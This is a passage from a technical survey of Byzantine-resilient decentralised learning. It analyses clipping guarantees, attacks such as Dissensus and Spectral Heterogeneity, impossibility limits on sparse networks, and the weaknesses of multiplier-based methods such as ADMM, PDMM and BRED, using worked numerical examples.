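The factor 4 is the product of two factors of 2. At most b of the 2b longest differences come from attackers, so between b and 2b of them are honest. Whatever the attackers add is no more than b times the radius, and the honest differences that reach the radius are at least as numerous. It follows that the squared error at a node is at most 2b times the sum of its squared differences from honest neighbours. Adding up over all nodes counts each honest link twice, which gives 4b. Gossip removes disagreement at a rate of at least μ2, so one round with step size η multiplies the squared distance from the true average by at most

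1 − η(μ2 − 4b).

The table applies this condition to ten honest nodes, with equal weights on all links. The last column gives the most that any algorithm could be guaranteed to tolerate given only μ2 and b, as explained below.

| Network of ten honest nodes | μ2 | Attacking neighbours per node, CS+ | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All linked to one another | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Two groups of five, each node linked to three in the other group | 6 | 1 | 2 |
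| Two groups of five, each node linked to one in the other group | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups of five with one link between them | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Earlier guarantees were weaker than the one for CS+. With 100 honest nodes that are all linked to one another, CS+ can tolerate 24 attacking neighbours per node. Discarding the b longest differences instead of shortening them requires 8b < μ2, which allows 12. The condition Wu and colleagues proved allows only one, because it gets stricter as the number of honest nodes grows.

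The guarantee covers one round at a time. In the fully linked network of ten with one attacker, a single round reduces the squared distance from the true average to at most 40% of its original value. Further rounds bring the honest nodes closer together, but the attacker can shift their average slightly in each one. The bound on the total squared shift is 4.4 times the original squared distance, so it does not rule out the nodes ending up farther from the true average after many rounds than when they started.

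### An attack built for networks

Lie He and colleagues designed the Dissensus attack, in which an attacker sends each node a message that offsets the pull of its honest neighbours. If a node at 0 has honest neighbours at 1 and 3 with equal weights, the attacker sends −4, and the node stays at 0 under plain gossip. The message resembles an honest one once the neighbours nearly agree. In a fully connected network, the attacker's pushes cancel out across the nodes and leave the honest average unchanged.

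Dissensus maximises disagreement in the next round, while Gaucher and colleagues' Spectral Heterogeneity attack is designed to create disagreement that lasts. In two groups of five clients with one link between them, a round of gossip at the largest permitted step size removes about 75% of an ordinary difference within a group, but only about 4% of the main difference between the groups. An attacker can therefore create longer-lasting disagreement by pushing the groups apart.

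For a general network, the attackers use the eigenvector of the Laplacian whose eigenvalue is the algebraic connectivity. The signs of its entries, one per node, split the network into two parts that are poorly connected to each other. The attackers push these parts further apart along the direction in which they already differ.

Gaucher and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with two groups of 13 honest nodes, each linked to eight nodes in the other group. It disrupted ClippedGossip, trimming and IOS more than Dissensus or an attack designed for systems with a central server did. CS+ was highly resilient. Each MNIST result comes from a single random seed.

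### Limits that apply to every defence

Gaucher and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on every network where 2b ≥ μ2. An improvement here means that the honest nodes' average squared distance from the true average falls by a fixed share from any starting point.

A network of six nodes shows why. The nodes form three pairs, and each node is linked to its partner and to one node in each of the other pairs. One pair consists of attackers, so each honest node has one attacker among its neighbours and b is 1. The four honest nodes form a ring, whose algebraic connectivity is 2, which equals 2b.

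Suppose pair A holds 0, one of the other two pairs reports 0, and the other reports 1. If the pair reporting 1 is attacking, all honest nodes already hold the true average, so A must stay at 0. If the pair reporting 0 is attacking, A receives the same messages, so it again stays at 0.

Suppose the honest pairs A and B hold 0 and 1 respectively, while the attackers report 0 to A and 1 to B. Each honest pair then receives its own value from the attackers and a different value from the other honest pair, so neither moves. The same construction works in larger networks, and giving every node more honest neighbours within its own group does not prevent it.

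The clipping guarantee would meet this limit if a node could identify its honest neighbours. It could then set its radius to the b-th largest honest difference, so that clipping affected b honest messages instead of up to 2b, and the condition would become 2b < μ2. CS+ falls short of this by a factor of two, and Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether a practical rule can close the gap. In a fully connected network, the limit allows fewer than a third of all nodes to be attackers, while CS+ tolerates fewer than a fifth.

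Despite the limit, networks with 2b ≥ μ2 can sometimes be protected. In He and colleagues' ring of five honest nodes, μ2 was 1.38 and every node had at least two attacking neighbours, yet ClippedGossip worked. The honest nodes had similar data, whereas the proof of the limit relies on groups of honest nodes that disagree. Other measures of a network's shape might also allow better guarantees for particular networks.

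A penalty with a fixed weight fails this test in any network with an attacking neighbour, because attackers can move even honest nodes that already agree. The theorems for network penalties are consistent with the limit, since they guarantee only a finite error, not an improvement.

He and colleagues proved a second limit, for two honest groups joined by a single link. Suppose the nodes in one group hold 0 and see two neighbouring groups, one holding 0 and the other 1. One neighbour is real, and the other is a single attacker with one link to each honest group, pretending to be a whole group. The true average is 0 if the real neighbour holds 0 and 0.5 if it holds 1. The first group cannot tell which neighbour is real, so its error is at least 0.25 in one of the two cases, however large the groups are. The argument assumes that nodes cannot verify the identity of distant nodes.

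Some of the harm an attacker did to the penalised network in the previous section may therefore be unavoidable. But an honest node can always train alone, so any error beyond what it would have had alone comes from the penalty.

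## Adding multipliers to the penalty, 2025 to 2026

A squared penalty never brings honest nodes into exact agreement, and a norm penalty does so only if its weight reaches the consensus threshold λ0, which no node knows in advance. An augmented Lagrangian combines a squared penalty of moderate weight with a multiplier for each link, which pushes the two linked nodes toward agreement and keeps growing as long as they disagree. This avoids both problems when nobody attacks, but attackers can exploit the accumulated multipliers.

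### Two nodes and one multiplier

Suppose two linked honest nodes have the losses ½x² and ½(x − 6)², so the consensus optimum is 3. With only the squared penalty (ρ/2)(x_2 − x_1)², they settle 6/(1 + 2ρ) apart. For ρ = 1 they settle at 2 and 4, and bringing them within 0.01 of each other would take a ρ of about 300.

The augmented Lagrangian adds a term with a multiplier p:

½x_1² + ½(x_2 − 6)² + p(x_2 − x_1) + (ρ/2)(x_2 − x_1)².

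The new term pulls node 1 up and node 2 down with a force of p. In each round, the nodes minimise the whole expression over x_1 and x_2 while p stays fixed, and then add their remaining disagreement to it:

p ← p + ρ(x_2 − x_1).

With ρ = 1 and p starting at 0, the first four rounds give these values:

| Round | x_1 | x_2 | p after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
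| 3 | 2.89 | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| 4 | 2.96 | 3.04 | 2.96 |

The gap shrinks to a third of its size each round and falls below 0.01 in the sixth, while p approaches 3, the force needed to hold node 1 at the optimum against its own loss. A norm penalty can supply this force only if λ is at least 3, whereas the multiplier reaches the right value without anyone choosing it. In a larger network, the multipliers converge to link forces that offset the honest nodes' gradients, as in the cut condition.

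Nodes cannot minimise the expression jointly because each knows only its own loss. ADMM and the primal-dual method of multipliers (PDMM) let each participant minimise its own part using the latest messages from the others. *Primal-dual methods for large-scale and distributed convex optimization and data analytics* (2019) described how to use PDMM for federated learning.

### How an attacker uses the stored force

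Suppose node 2 is an attacker that always sends 12. With the squared penalty alone, node 1 would settle at 6. With the multiplier, it moves to 6, then 9, then 10.5, and approaches 12, because p stops growing only when the two values agree. The multiplier therefore makes an honest node agree exactly with an attacker, just as it would with another honest node.

The attacker does not need to send extreme values either. If it always sends a value 1 above node 1's current model, p grows by 1 in every round, and after 1,000 rounds node 1's model has reached 1,000. Clipping every difference to a length of 1 would not help, because no difference is longer than that. Dong's server had the same problem with its stored states.

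### Caps, leaks and broken links

The most direct remedy is to cap the total force on the link, p + ρ(x_2 − x_1), at some λ and store the capped value as the new p. An attacker can then pull node 1 no further than λ. But the two honest nodes agree only if λ is at least 3. With a cap of 2 they stop at 2 and 4, as they would under a norm penalty of weight 2.

With a cap on every link, as in the ADMM algorithm of Ben-Ameur and colleagues, the method solves the total variation problem. The cut condition therefore applies again, so a bottleneck between two groups raises the cap on every link, including the attackers' links.

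A leak also limits the stored force. If p loses a tenth of its value before each update, and the nodes clip every difference to a length of 1, an attacker can never build p up beyond 10. But honest nodes then no longer agree exactly, because the leak removes some of the force that holds them together, and a small disagreement has to remain to replace it. In the two-node example, the final gap is 0.26.

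*Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) analyses a weakness in gradient tracking, a related method. Each node keeps an estimate of the network's average gradient, called a tracker. It updates the tracker by averaging it with its neighbours' trackers and adding the latest change in its own gradient. The tracker accumulates past messages much as a multiplier does. Even when nodes clip every message, the attackers' contributions add up, which Dezhboro and colleagues describe as "pure accumulation with no contraction".

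Their leaky version keeps the squared error bounded, with a contribution from attackers of order

((1 − β)/β)² ζ².

Here β is the strength of the leak, and ζ is the clipping radius multiplied by the largest total weight that attackers have at any honest node. The coefficient of ζ² is 81 for β = 0.1 and 1 for β = 0.5. With a stronger leak, the proof requires smaller training steps, especially in poorly connected networks. The nodes also randomly ignore neighbours whose models or trackers differ greatly from their own. If this cut off the attackers completely, only the error from random batches would remain, even without a leak. On MNIST, the leaky method was up to 4.3 percentage points more accurate than the trimmed mean under attacks designed to be hard to detect.

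Nodes can also cut suspicious links permanently. *A Dynamically Weighted ADMM Framework for Byzantine Resilience* (Vijay, Pant and colleagues, 2025) gives each link a weight of 100/(φ + 100), where φ is a running measure of past disagreement on that link. Once φ reaches 400, the weight is 0.2 and the nodes drop the link.

The simulation used ten nodes with quadratic losses in three parameters and ran for 250 rounds. In one attack, the false part of each message grew by 1 per round. The error of ordinary ADMM kept growing while the weighted version settled, and the final gap between them was on the order of 1,000. This test does not isolate the effect of the multipliers, because the false messages also grew. When attackers instead added random noise with a mean of 1, the weighted version was still closer to the true solution, but by much less.

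The theorem behind this method assumes that the nodes eventually identify the attackers and cut all their links. The total damage is then finite and the honest nodes converge, though not necessarily to their optimum. The theorem does not cover an attacker that keeps its disagreement below the threshold, because that attacker keeps its link.

Gaucher and colleagues, whose dual approach clips each change to a multiplier with an adaptive radius, leave general convex losses as an open problem.

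### Is PDMM robust by its structure?

Xia, Yu and Li (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, make a stronger claim, namely that ADMM and PDMM limit attackers without any added defence. In their version of PDMM with a server, client i receives a target t_i and chooses its model x_i to

minimise f_i(x_i) + (c/2)‖x_i − t_i‖²,

where c is the penalty weight. It then sends the message m_i = 2x_i − t_i. The server averages all the messages to get its own model x_0, and gives client i the new target 2x_0 − m_i.

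Each client's target implicitly includes the multiplier. At the consensus optimum x*, where all models agree, client i's target is x* + ∇f_i(x*)/c, so the gradient of the squared penalty exactly cancels ∇f_i(x*). Without a server, nodes exchange the same kinds of messages with their neighbours.

Xia and colleagues argue that the penalty on disagreement restrains attackers, but a single attacker can still set the server's model to any value in a given round, as it can in federated averaging. This is because the penalty is squared, so its pull has no limit, and the server takes a plain average.

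An attacker can also do lasting damage by repeating one false message. A client that sends z in every round behaves exactly like an honest client with the loss (c/2)‖x − z‖², so PDMM converges to a compromise between the honest losses and this false one. Suppose eight honest clients have the loss ½(x − 1)², two attackers always send z, and c is 1. The server's model then converges to (8 + 2z)/10, which is −19.2 for z = −100. The attackers can move it as far as they like by choosing a more extreme z.

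For theoretical support, Xia and colleagues cite earlier work on rounding errors and inexact computation for the claim that PDMM tolerates finite perturbations. They take this to mean that training stays stable if the attack lasts a limited number of rounds or its noise is bounded. A Byzantine client need not meet either condition, and they do not prove a bound on the damage from arbitrary messages, so the evidence for robustness is experimental.

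The experiments used a two-layer neural network and ten clients with similar data. Two of the clients attacked during the first 600 of 1,000 rounds, either by reversing the signs of their models or by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2. The table shows how much higher PDMM's reported test accuracy was than that of federated averaging. The version without a server used a random network of ten nodes.

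| Attack and dataset | With a server | Without a server |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed signs, MNIST | 56% | 37% |
| Reversed signs, Fashion-MNIST | 37% | 40% |
| Gaussian noise, Olivetti faces | 8.75% | not stated |

These gains are large, but they are over federated averaging, which has no defence. Xia and colleagues mention the trimmed mean and Krum but test neither, so the results do not show whether PDMM can compete with robust aggregation. The attacks were also mild, because reversing a model's signs does not increase its magnitude. The tests did not include heterogeneous data, which cause most of the difficulty for other defences.

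Part of the gain may depend on the choice of c. A similar calculation shows that a repeated false message has roughly the same pull in federated averaging, with the ten local steps of size 0.05 used on MNIST, as in PDMM with c = 2. PDMM would be less sensitive to such a message than federated averaging if c were smaller, and more sensitive if c were larger. Xia and colleagues do not report the value of c they used.

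### Scaled dual ascent on sparse networks

Other methods use multipliers to speed up training and rely on a separate defence against Byzantine clients. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation*, study problems such as dividing electricity production among generators, where the nodes share multipliers and do not need a common model. Their method protects the multipliers with robust aggregation and adaptive clipping.

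*Improving the Robustness-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning over Sparse Networks* (Li, Cao and Song, ICML 2026) addresses the slow progress of robust methods when training a common model on poorly connected networks. Ordinary decentralised training with a constant step size is biased when data differ between nodes, because each node's own gradient keeps pulling it away from the common model. Exact Diffusion removes this bias with a correction that carries over from round to round, much like a multiplier.

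If nodes combine Exact Diffusion directly with robust aggregation, the small errors of each round can accumulate in Exact Diffusion's correction. Li, Cao and Song therefore scale the steps that update the multipliers, a technique they call scaled dual ascent. Their method, BRED, combines this technique with Exact Diffusion and robust aggregation.

In the two-node example, if the nodes add only a hundredth of each difference to p, an attacker that stays 1 above node 1 builds up a stored force of 10 rather than 1,000 after 1,000 rounds. But two honest nodes then need about 800 rounds to come within 0.01 of each other, compared with six before. Reducing the steps by a constant factor slows the accumulation without capping it, so the aggregation rule still has to keep the error in each round small.

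Li, Cao and Song measure progress by transient complexity, the number of rounds before the shape of the network stops slowing training. After that, adding nodes speeds up training in proportion to their number. Earlier robust methods based on ordinary decentralised training had a transient complexity of order γ⁻⁶, where γ is the spectral gap. BRED achieves γ⁻² if the share δ of attackers is small. Otherwise a term of order δ²γ⁻⁶ dominates. A variant with momentum, BRED-M, reduces this term to δ²γ⁻⁴.

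The table gives these powers for three ten-node networks with Metropolis–Hastings weights. These powers leave out all other factors, so they show how strongly the network's shape matters but not how many rounds training takes.

| Network | γ | γ⁻² | γ⁻⁴ | γ⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All linked to one another | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | 0.13 | 62 | 3,800 | 235,000 |
| Two groups of five with one link between them | 0.05 | 400 | 163,000 | 66 million |

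How small δ must be also depends on the network. If the constants in the two terms are similar, the attackers' term stays below γ⁻² as long as δ is less than γ² for BRED, or less than γ for BRED-M. On the ring, these limits are about 1.6% for BRED and 13% for BRED-M. For the two groups, they are about 0.25% and 5%, so momentum makes the result relevant to far more realistic numbers of attackers.

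This is a substantial gain in speed, but it does not provide a network penalty with a guarantee like RSA's. BRED's protection comes from robust aggregation, without which the multipliers would be open to attack. Transient complexity measures how long a sparse network delays training, not how far attackers can keep the final models from the optimum. The limits that Gaucher and colleagues and He and colleagues proved for sparse networks apply to averaging by any algorithm, so adding multipliers cannot remove them.
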